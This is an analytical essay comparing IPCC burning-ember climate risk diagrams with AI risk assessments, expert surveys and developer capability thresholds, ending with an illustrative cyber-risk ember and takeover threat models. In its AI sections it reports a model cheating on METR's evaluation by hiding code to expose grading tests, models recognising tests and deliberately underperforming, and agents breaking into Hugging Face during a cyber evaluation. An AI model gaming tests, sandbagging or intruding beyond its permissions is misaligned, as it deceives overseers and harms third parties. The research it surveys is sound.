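As with the reasons for concern, confidence falls as the risk level rises. Marbaix and colleagues suggest that the Paris Agreement contributed to this pattern by drawing research towards warming of 1.5 and 2 °C.

The table also leaves out bars without a transition to very high risk. Only 39 of the 57 global embers have one, although all 57 have a transition to high risk. For some of the other 18, the assessment may not have covered high enough temperatures. The 2018 special report, for instance, didn't assess risks beyond 2.5 °C.

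The finding that the typical ember turns red by about 2 °C therefore rests mostly on judgments with medium confidence. Averaging many of them reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but the experts drew on overlapping literature, so they may well have erred in the same direction.

### The estimated effect of high adaptation

For people and the services they get from ecosystems, high adaptation lowers the median risk at 2 °C from high to moderate. Marbaix and colleagues estimate that it delays the start of the transition to high risk by about 0.5 °C of warming and the end by about 1 °C.

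This is a large benefit, but the comparison sets the embers that assume high adaptation against all other embers for human systems, including many that have no high-adaptation version. IPCC authors had assessed only 29 of the database's 112 risks at more than one level of adaptation. If they tended to choose risks for which they already knew of measures that work, the estimate will be too optimistic for the rest.

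Some of the difference may have other causes. Several embers use a storyline of sustainable development to represent high adaptation. That storyline also has slower population growth, so fewer people would be exposed even without adaptation. It would also tend to have lower emissions, and IPCC authors cut some of these bars off at 2 or 3 °C because the storyline doesn't get any warmer. As a result, there is least evidence on adaptation at high temperatures, where people would need to adapt most.

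Researchers have drawn no high-adaptation ember for ecosystems because they know too little about how far people could help a forest or a fish population adjust. Readers therefore can't infer that the same 0.5 to 1 °C applies to them.

Comparing different levels of adaptation for one risk is more informative. The 2018 report assessed illness and death from heat assuming that people adjusted without planned measures, and rated the risk between slightly above moderate and high for warming of 1.5 to 2.5 °C. The 2022 report assessed the same risk at the same temperatures under three levels of adaptation, and its ratings ranged from moderate to very high. The single bar from 2018 did not show how much good preparation could lower the risk or poor preparation could raise it.

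### Nothing above purple

At 3 °C of warming, 30 of the 64 regional embers are already at very high risk, so they stay the same purple at 4 °C. The index has the same limit, because no ember can score above 3. Above about 3 °C of warming, this limit pulls the mean below the median.

For some risks the ceiling is reasonable. As Marbaix and colleagues put it, "human lives and species cannot be lost twice". Once warming has killed a reef, further warming can't do it much more harm. But a heatwave that kills 10,000 people and one that kills a million could both meet the criteria for purple, and so could the loss of a single ecosystem.

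In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) propose definitions for outcomes well beyond this. They define global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing 25% of the world's population, with severe disruption to critical systems such as food, within years or decades. Today that would mean about 2 billion deaths. Global decimation risk covers a loss of at least 10%. They admit that these thresholds are partly arbitrary, but the thresholds distinguish outcomes that the embers group together. Warm-water corals and deaths from ozone pollution with limited adaptation are among the global embers that are purple at 3 °C. Both are serious, but neither is close to a loss of 10% of humanity.

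The ceiling also hides changes in less extreme risks. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the four regions that grow the most maize, the annual chance of production losses above 10% rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. The IPCC's ember for food stability is fully purple by 2.5 °C, so it can't show any increase in risk beyond that.

An extra colour, like the purple-black in the 2019 chapter on sea-level rise, would be easy to draw. Defining a level for global catastrophe would be harder, and experts would have little evidence for the temperature at which it begins. An easier improvement would be to mark the bars where harm keeps growing after the colour stops changing, so that readers could distinguish those risks from ones that have reached their maximum.

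### Is high warming understudied?

Kemp and colleagues think the lack of research on extreme outcomes is dangerous. One of them, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, also co-wrote the 2001 chapter that introduced the reasons for concern. They cite text-mining studies of IPCC reports, which found that warming of 3 °C or more gets less coverage than its likelihood would justify, and that coverage has shifted towards 2 °C and below. They blame this on the temperature targets, the IPCC's need for consensus and a scientific culture in which scientists prefer to "err on the side of least drama".

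They argue that such warming is worth studying even if it isn't the most likely outcome. When they wrote, the world was on course for 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100. Even if emissions were known exactly, the climate's response would still be uncertain. The IPCC's assessment left an 18% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 4.5 °C of warming. The calls for the IPCC to show likelihood as well as severity reflect the same concern with unlikely but very damaging outcomes.

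Kemp and colleagues set 3 °C by 2100 as their marker for extreme climate change, partly because all the reasons for concern reach high or very high risk between 2 and 3 °C. This is a fair use of the diagram, since the 2022 bars show at least high risk for every reason for concern from 2.5 °C. The colours are evidence of severe harm, but they don't show that a global catastrophe becomes plausible at that point, so Kemp and colleagues have to rely on other arguments to show that.

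One of these is about how harms combine. In their example, a cyclone destroys a region's power supply, then a deadly heatwave strikes people who have no way to keep cool. Separate embers for storms and heat could each be accurate and still miss most of these deaths. Marbaix and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their averages include interactions between risks only where the original assessments did, and adding up separate bars can't supply the missing ones.

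Kemp and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies. Food shortages, economic damage and the loss of land could weaken several states at once, and conflict or disease could then do more damage than the weather. Climate change could also make it harder to recover from an unrelated disaster, such as a nuclear war. These mechanisms are plausible but much harder to link to a specific temperature than coral bleaching is.

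In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agree that scientists should study catastrophic outcomes, but object that such scenarios already have high priority in research and public debate, and that exaggerating the likelihood of catastrophe has its own risks. Kemp, Xu and colleagues reply that counting how often the IPCC's 2022 report used two high-emission scenarios is a poor measure of how well it assessed catastrophic risk.

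The two sides are partly measuring different things. Researchers can use a very high emissions scenario to project the yield of one crop without examining what would happen if several harvests failed and governments banned exports. Many studies like this would support Burgess and colleagues' claim about scenarios and still leave the gap that Kemp and colleagues describe. IPCC authors also considered severe outcomes in the embers, placing 99 transitions to very high risk, but they had low confidence in about a quarter of them, and the scale has no level above very high.

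It is less clear who should fill the gap. Kemp, Xu and colleagues, replying to another letter by Ruhl and Craig, concede that the IPCC is slow and that consensus tends to produce "lowest-common-denominator outcomes". They still see value in using it because few other bodies have as much legitimacy and experience. That seems a reasonable compromise if IPCC authors can publish their disagreements, since a panel that has to agree on one temperature for global catastrophe may well give none.

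### What readers take from the colours

The database records experts' use of the colours, so it can't show how readers understand them. A policymaker might take red to mean that harm is probable, or assume that a bar that stays purple from 2 to 4 °C shows a risk that has stopped growing. Finding out how common such mistakes are would require experiments with readers, which Marbaix and colleagues didn't run.

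Jordan Harold, a psychologist who studies how people interpret scientific evidence, worked with IPCC authors and policymakers on figures for several of the Sixth Assessment cycle's summaries. He and Irene Lorenzoni also wrote a chapter on visuals in *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022). Advice like his can catch confusing labels before publication, but it can't replace measuring how many people misread the finished diagram.

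A simple test could show one group of readers an ordinary ember and another group the same ember with a note that harm continues to grow within the purple. Both groups would say whether 4 °C is worse than 3 °C for that risk, and how likely they think the harm is at each temperature. If the first group more often saw no difference, the ceiling would be misleading readers as well as limiting the data. The second question would show how many readers infer a probability from the colour, even though the colours don't represent probability.

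### Proposals for the Seventh Assessment Report

Marbaix and four colleagues make several non-binding suggestions for the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report. The most practical is to record what each ember covers, and why each transition is placed where it is, during the elicitation. They have a draft online tool for combining experts' answers, which they think could be expanded to support the whole process and reduce copying errors.

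They also want embers for every region. Lack of evidence is one obstacle, and elicitation can be another. The 2022 chapter on Central and South America had a diagram in its second draft but dropped it because of difficulties with the elicitation. The ocean embers also need updating, because the 2022 report didn't revise them and research on a possible weakening of the Atlantic currents has since advanced.

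They propose describing each level of adaptation by how far it departs from current practice, how widely people apply it, how quickly it happens and whether it overcomes existing limits. They hope that a planned update of the IPCC's technical guidelines on impacts and adaptation will make such definitions more consistent. New embers could also cover the side effects of climate policy. The 2019 land report did this for energy crops, with the crops' land area on the axis instead of temperature. Other embers could show what happens if warming passes 1.5 °C and later falls back.

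Reassessing the existing risks may be more valuable than adding new ones, though new ones would fill gaps. Marbaix and colleagues recommend keeping the same risks, definitions and methods wherever possible, and documenting any change. The next assessment could then compare dozens of specific risks with their earlier ratings, instead of only five broad ones. If the thresholds for wildfire, malaria and fisheries all fell under unchanged definitions, researchers could check each fall against new studies of that risk. If a threshold fell with little new evidence to support the change, that would suggest the experts' standards had shifted.

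## 2023–2026: how panels and developers grade AI risk

Two international panels now assess artificial intelligence (AI) for governments, much as the IPCC assesses climate change, but they describe the risks in prose. The closest equivalents to an ember are a late 2025 survey, in which a research team asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, and the grades AI companies give their own models against thresholds for dangerous abilities.

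### Two panels that report in prose

The countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the UK commissioned a series of reports on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl led the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had more than 100 contributors. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the contributing experts had full discretion over the content. They could therefore have published a diagram like the embers without government approval.

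The series lists risks but does not place them on a common scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that it has catalogued threats ranging from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control over AI. They ran their own study partly because few researchers had compared such threats systematically.

The first edition, from January 2025, dealt with disagreement by listing the opposing views. On loss of control it said that "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", while others saw a modest likelihood but thought the severity warranted attention, according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. The experts also disagreed about timing. Information Age's *Experts warn of AI dangers in major new report* quotes the view that the worst risks are decades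 away. Listing the views reveals more disagreement than an ember, which shows only what a group agreed on, but readers can't tell how many experts held each view or what probability they meant by "likely".

The UN General Assembly set up the second panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. The United Nations (2026) says the panel's 40 members serve independently of any government or company, and their first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Bletchley series and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than agreement between panels with separate leadership.

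The panel has so far published one report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026). At the United Nations launch briefing, a member said that the panel had written it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. The report gives a main takeaway and key points for each of seven domains. The sections on AI science, social uses, the economy and security contain no risk levels or confidence ratings, and they express uncertainty mostly with words such as "may" and "could".

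Its discussion of jobs shows why a confidence rating would help. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the results could also differ because of the studies' methods. An IPCC author would have had to rate how far the evidence agreed, which would have helped readers judge how much to trust the panel's explanation.

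The panel reports one set of numerical forecasts from experts. The median economist expected US total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) to grow by about 1.2% a year up to 2030. The median forecast was 1.9 to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement among the experts remained when they assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they disagreed about how labour markets would absorb it.

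The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, so the panel can't fully assess weapons. But experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues named weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns more often than any other category.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

That study used the Delphi method in three online rounds between September and November 2025. To qualify, experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The feedback between rounds included AI-generated summaries of the experts' comments, but participants could also read the originals. Unlike the IPCC panels, they did not have to defend a figure in front of colleagues or agree on a shared one.

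The 24 risks came from a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels to show how likely each level of harm was by 2030. The levels were defined for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

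| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | none to minor injuries | under $10,000 | none to slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover |
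| 5. Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | global democratic collapse |

In this format, an expert could say that a risk will probably do moderate harm but has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, which an ember does not show because it has one colour at each temperature.

The experts considered two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

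| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

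"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, they rated every risk less severe on average, but five still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%. Three of these are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

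Saeri and colleagues kept the description of mitigations short to avoid steering experts' answers, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined quite different policies. The IPCC's ember for coastal flooding in Europe has the same weakness.

The averages in the severity column hide differences in the chance of catastrophe. The five averages are within 0.05 of each other, while the chances of catastrophe run from 12.8% to 21.5%. Two experts can both average 3.5 even if only one of them thinks a catastrophe is possible. The first might put 50 points on substantial harm and 50 on severe, and the second 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. Like the numerical index built from embers, the average also treats the steps between levels as equal, although the "severe" level alone runs up to a million deaths.

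### What counts as a catastrophe

The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the chance of any of several outcomes, including a million deaths, $100 billion of losses, or a worldwide collapse of privacy or democracy. The experts didn't have to say which they had in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equally bad.

The threshold is probably easier to reach through financial losses. In a pilot, the threshold for catastrophic losses was $10 billion, but the team raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year. The change left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" losses, and a loss of $50 billion falls within it.

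Earlier forecasting tournaments used a much higher threshold for "catastrophic", around 800 million deaths, and produced probability estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. Those estimates are consistent with the new ones because the events are so different, but a reader who sees only "catastrophic" in both places could conclude that experts had become far more alarmed.

The team's own summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, makes such misreadings easier. One of its headlines is that 18 of the 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The paper itself explains that the percentages summarise what experts believe and have not been calibrated against real events. It also warns against combining them. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helped design a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and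 one disaster could set off others. It would therefore be wrong to treat the 18 risks as independent 10% chances, which would imply about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

One participant raised a problem that IPCC authors also face when they attribute harm to climate change. Some statistical formulas for estimating kidney function overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who may then die waiting for a transplant. The participant asked whether all these deaths should count as harm from the formula, or only those beyond the number expected under the most plausible alternative. The two counts could differ greatly if the alternative is an expensive test that the same patients couldn't get. The Delphi scale has no equivalent of the IPCC's attribution rule, so two experts could agree on every fact about the formula and still choose different levels.

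### Disagreement behind the averages

The confidence intervals in the results show how precisely the study measured the group's average, but give little indication of how far individuals disagreed. The average would also be 21.5% if half the experts answered 0% and half answered 43%. For dangerous capabilities, which 120 experts rated, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation of roughly 26 percentage points, which is larger than the average.

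Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially from misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals), dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. In comments on misalignment, some experts doubted that AI systems have goals of their own, while others thought the problem was unlikely but would quickly become catastrophic if it happened. Averaging these views may produce an estimate that few of the experts agree with.

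The experts agreed more about who was vulnerable and who was responsible. They rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. The study counted a consensus on these ratings when at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched the median, although the supplement gives this second threshold as 50%. The team set no such test for severity, because the experts had answered with distributions.

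The sample has clear weaknesses. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. About 79% of the experts who gave a region were from North America or Europe, and only nine worked for a leading AI company. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the team says the bank did not influence the analysis.

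However, the data are public, so other researchers can study the spread of answers directly, which they can't do for the IPCC's 2022 panels.

The ratings may also have dated quickly. In April 2026, a few months after the last round, developers of the Firefox web browser fixed 423 security bugs with the help of advanced AI models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, according to the United Nations. The same ability also helps attackers find bugs. Ratings of AI-assisted cyberattacks therefore probably need updating more often than embers for coral reefs, which can wait several years.

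### Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have to judge individual models much more often, usually before each major release. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit the companies to safeguards when a model reaches a threshold.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

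On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The rating did not stop the company from starting to release the model to selected customers two days later, with the most powerful cyber abilities restricted to a small group.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the first for help with known types of weapon and the second for help with novel ones. In September 2026 it found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the first but not the second.

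These levels grade what one model can do, whereas an ember's colours, from yellow to red to purple, show the total risk to something people value. In the IPCC's terms, a threshold covers part of the hazard and leaves out exposure and vulnerability. A very capable model that only a few trusted security teams can use may pose less danger than a weaker one that anyone can download. The United Nations notes that users can strip the safeguards from downloadable models, and that the developers can't see what happens next. A list of every company's grades would not show how much risk the world faces from cyberattacks.

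The burden of proof also differs. A moderate rating from the IPCC normally depends on detected harm, but an AI company can act before anyone has been harmed, which makes sense when the harm could be sudden. In August 2026, before it settled on a level for Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls.

The evidence comes mainly from tests that the company being assessed largely designs. The UN panel notes that developers define their own thresholds, without standardised evaluation or outside verification, and that government experts mostly see the test results companies choose to share. Unlike a reef being surveyed, a model can also sometimes recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it.

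IPCC authors can colour a bar purple without having to act on it, but a developer that rates its own model Critical takes on costs and may lose customers to a rival. The developer therefore has a reason to place a borderline model in the lower category. It can also change the duties that come with each level. Saeri and colleagues, discussing how self-regulation can fail, cite a 2026 article in *Time* reporting that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge.

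Developers usually publish one verdict per threshold, without the kind of ratings the Delphi study made public, so readers can't see how close the decision was. For a borderline model, it would be useful to know whether the company's evaluators were split.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal to draw burning embers for AI or to sort AI risks into reasons for concern. The most similar-looking chart, in the Delphi study, runs from yellow to red, but its colours show how many experts placed each risk among their top three concerns.

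## What a burning-ember diagram for AI would need

An ember has five parts: an axis, a risk category, defined levels, a body of evidence and a procedure for collecting judgments. The procedure would transfer to AI fairly easily, but the axis would be the hardest part to replace, because AI has no measurement as well understood as temperature.

### Three candidate axes

| Axis | Recent value | Main advantage | Main problem |
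|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | rarely published for the newest models | regulators can estimate it before a model exists | an increasingly poor guide to ability |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | combines many tests and separates recent models | measures general ability, not dangerous ability |
| METR's time horizon | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours (GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026) | has a unit that readers understand | unreliable for the most capable models |

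Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. It is the closest of the three to a physical quantity. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI.

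But colours placed against compute in 2025 would already be out of date, because the same increase in compute now seems to come with a larger increase in ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was sure faster growth in compute had not caused the speed-up, and that METR attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI in the research itself.

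The second candidate, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 on 9 November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a new way of calculating the scores that also lets Epoch estimate how certain a ranking is. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and 99% that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

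A single score leaves out differences that matter for particular risks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that Astra, when it came out, led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Software engineering is closer to hacking than mathematics is, so the overall score may put the two models in the wrong order for a bar on cyberattacks. Astra's overall score also rose from 166 to 169 between Lee's analysis and the November newsletter, although the model was the same.

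The third candidate is METR's 50% time horizon. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Readers unfamiliar with benchmarks can understand "eleven hours", but the number depends heavily on how METR scores the test.

### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but leaves no data for several of the longest tasks.

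METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. In January, METR (2026) had estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the difference made by the choice of scoring rule equals more than a year and a half of progress.

Temperature has measurement problems too, but they are small compared with the transitions on an ember. The IPCC's 10% allowance for mixing air and sea-surface readings is 0.14 °C at today's warming, while every transition to high or very high risk on the 2022 bars for the reasons for concern is at least 0.5 °C wide. On an AI diagram, a year and a half of progress could easily cover an entire transition.

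The scale also depends on the tasks used. When METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

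METR has since added longer, more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse where the work called for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities most relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure as they improve.

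OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) completed 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. This suggests a 50% horizon of around two to four hours, well below even METR's lowest figure for Sol. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks and the models differ, and OpenAI's success rate ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the type of work. Still, a panel using time horizons would have to specify whose tasks they were measured on.

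The ECI is probably the least bad of the three for comparing recent models, so the illustration below uses it.

### Categories for AI risks

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers six possible categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. Chin included the first three because leading developers already test for them, and the rest because they have different features and people increasingly see them as credible.

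Most of these categories describe causes, whereas the IPCC's reasons for concern mostly describe the kind of harm or who suffers it. Chin's list works well for narrow embers, such as the IPCC's bars for wildfire or malaria. A set of broad AI bars would also need something like the IPCC's category for the distribution of impacts, because a global total could hide a risk that fell entirely on one group of workers.

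The categories would overlap, as the IPCC's do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was a cyberattack, but no human attacker ordered it, so it also counts as evidence on loss of control. A panel could use it for both bars as long as nobody added the bars together.

### Evidence and procedure

IPCC authors work mainly from published studies, but much of the best evidence on AI belongs to the companies that build it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable motive, but a second panel couldn't repeat the assessment from the evidence that remains.

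A panel would also have to decide how much weight to give the opinions of people inside AI companies. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed isn't the same as the company's. If a panel simply asked experts "How much faster is AI research now?", their answers would mix the two.

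The procedure needs less adaptation. An AI panel could write its protocol in advance and collect private estimates with reasons before any discussion, as the IPCC did for its 2019 land report. Cooke's classical model needs test questions with known answers, which an AI panel could find more easily than a climate panel because the AI field produces new ones every few months. For example, the organisers could ask in January what the highest ECI score will be in June. The answers would reveal which experts are badly overconfident, though forecasting scores well wouldn't prove that someone can judge harm.

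### An illustrative ember for AI-enabled cyberattack

This example illustrates the method and is not a finding about cyber risk. The three experts and all their estimates are fictional, but the evidence is real.

The axis is the highest ECI score of any released model. The bar covers harm from cyberattacks carried out with or by AI, whether or not a person ordered them. The first version assumes that safeguards stay as they were in November 2026, much as the 2022 embers for the reasons for concern assumed little or no additional adaptation. The levels follow the IPCC's definitions from 2014:

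- **White (undetectable):** investigators can't detect harm from cyberattacks and attribute it to AI.
- **Yellow (moderate):** they can do both, with at least medium confidence.
- **Red (high):** AI-enabled attacks cause severe and widespread harm, such as repeated shutdowns of hospitals or payment systems in several countries.
- **Purple (very high):** the harm is severe, widespread and persistent, and defenders have few ways left to limit it.

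The Hugging Face breach is good evidence for yellow, because investigators traced it to AI agents and didn't have to estimate what human hackers would have done anyway. That estimate would be much harder to make for a breach by an ordinary criminal group that used AI to write part of its code. But one breach is limited evidence for choosing a colour, so the panel might give this transition only medium confidence.

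The evidence for red is mixed. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Without human input, it used security fixes that the developers had published but users hadn't yet received to build web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. However, the researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome.

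This shows only what an attacker could do. Stewart (2026), in the October *Epoch Brief*, links to Epoch data on whether growing cyber abilities are affecting people's lives. In those data, the number of cyber incidents appears to have stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. A flat count is evidence against colouring the current risk red. It is weaker evidence about the near future, because victims may discover attacks late and the count gives a stolen password the same weight as an attack that closes a hospital.

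Suppose three experts study this evidence and privately estimate where the bar changes from yellow to red.

| Fictional expert | Start | Midpoint | End | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | 172 | 178 | 186 | downloadable models can already build attacks |
| Insurance analyst | 180 | 192 | 204 | recorded incidents haven't risen |
| Model tester | 176 | 184 | 210 | much depends on how fast users receive fixes |
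| **Median** | **176** | **184** | **204** | |

Averaging the midpoints instead of taking the median would give about 185, so the choice hardly matters here. The 14-point gap between the engineer's midpoint and the analyst's matters more, because it corresponds to about a year of progress. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the record score had been rising by about 14 points a year.

For the change from white to yellow, suppose the same procedure gives a range of 154 to 168, with a midpoint of 162. For the change to purple, the model tester declines to answer, and the other two give an average range of 196 to 216, with a midpoint of 205. The bar would start turning purple at 196, before it had finished turning red at 204. One bar can't show that overlap, so the panel agrees to end the change to red and begin the change to purple at 200, and notes that it did so to fit the diagram.

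### A second bar for stronger safeguards

IPCC authors sometimes draw a second ember for the same risk, assuming more adaptation. The equivalent for AI is a second ember that assumes stronger safeguards, which the panel has to define before it makes any estimates.

The safeguards in this example are that developers release their strongest hacking models only to vetted defenders, and that software companies get fixes to users before attackers can study those fixes. Developers already do the first in some cases. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, only approved security customers can use OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox.

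The engineer doubts that vetting helps much once a downloadable model has similar abilities, and moves the midpoint for red only from 178 to 182. The analyst expects faster fixes to prevent most large attacks, and moves the midpoint from 192 to 208. The tester moves it from 184 to 194. The new median is 194, and the combined range is 182 to 214. None of them will place purple on this bar below 220, the top of the diagram.

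| ECI score | Present safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | white | white |
| 162 | halfway to yellow | halfway to yellow |
| 174 (record in November 2026) | yellow | yellow |
| 184 | halfway to red | yellow, just starting to turn |
| 194 | mostly red | halfway to red |
| 205 | halfway to purple | mostly red |
| 216 | purple | red |

The bars share their first transition because new safeguards can't undo harm that has already occurred. After that, the safeguards move the midpoint for red by ten points, which would delay it by eight or nine months at 14 points a year. The second bar still turns red, but a government could use the extra time to improve defences further.

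### Loss of control and large-scale singular events

A bar for loss of human control over AI would be much harder to draw. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) analyses the worst case, in which AI systems take control of the world, people can no longer shut them down, and catastrophe follows. This has never happened, and most of the research on it is theoretical.

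Experts also disagree about how people could lose control of AI. In one scenario, a single system rapidly increases its own abilities and overpowers any opposition. In another, people gradually hand control of the economy and infrastructure to many connected systems until they can't take it back. An ECI score might be a suitable axis for the first scenario, but the second depends more on how much work people delegate. The two would need separate bars and probably separate axes.

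Baum lists seven characteristics that could matter. Six are abilities: amplifying one's own intelligence, strategising, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and being economically productive. The seventh is dangerous goals. In a highly simplified model, the risk is the probability that systems with the six abilities could take over, multiplied by the probability that their goals would make them do so with catastrophic results.

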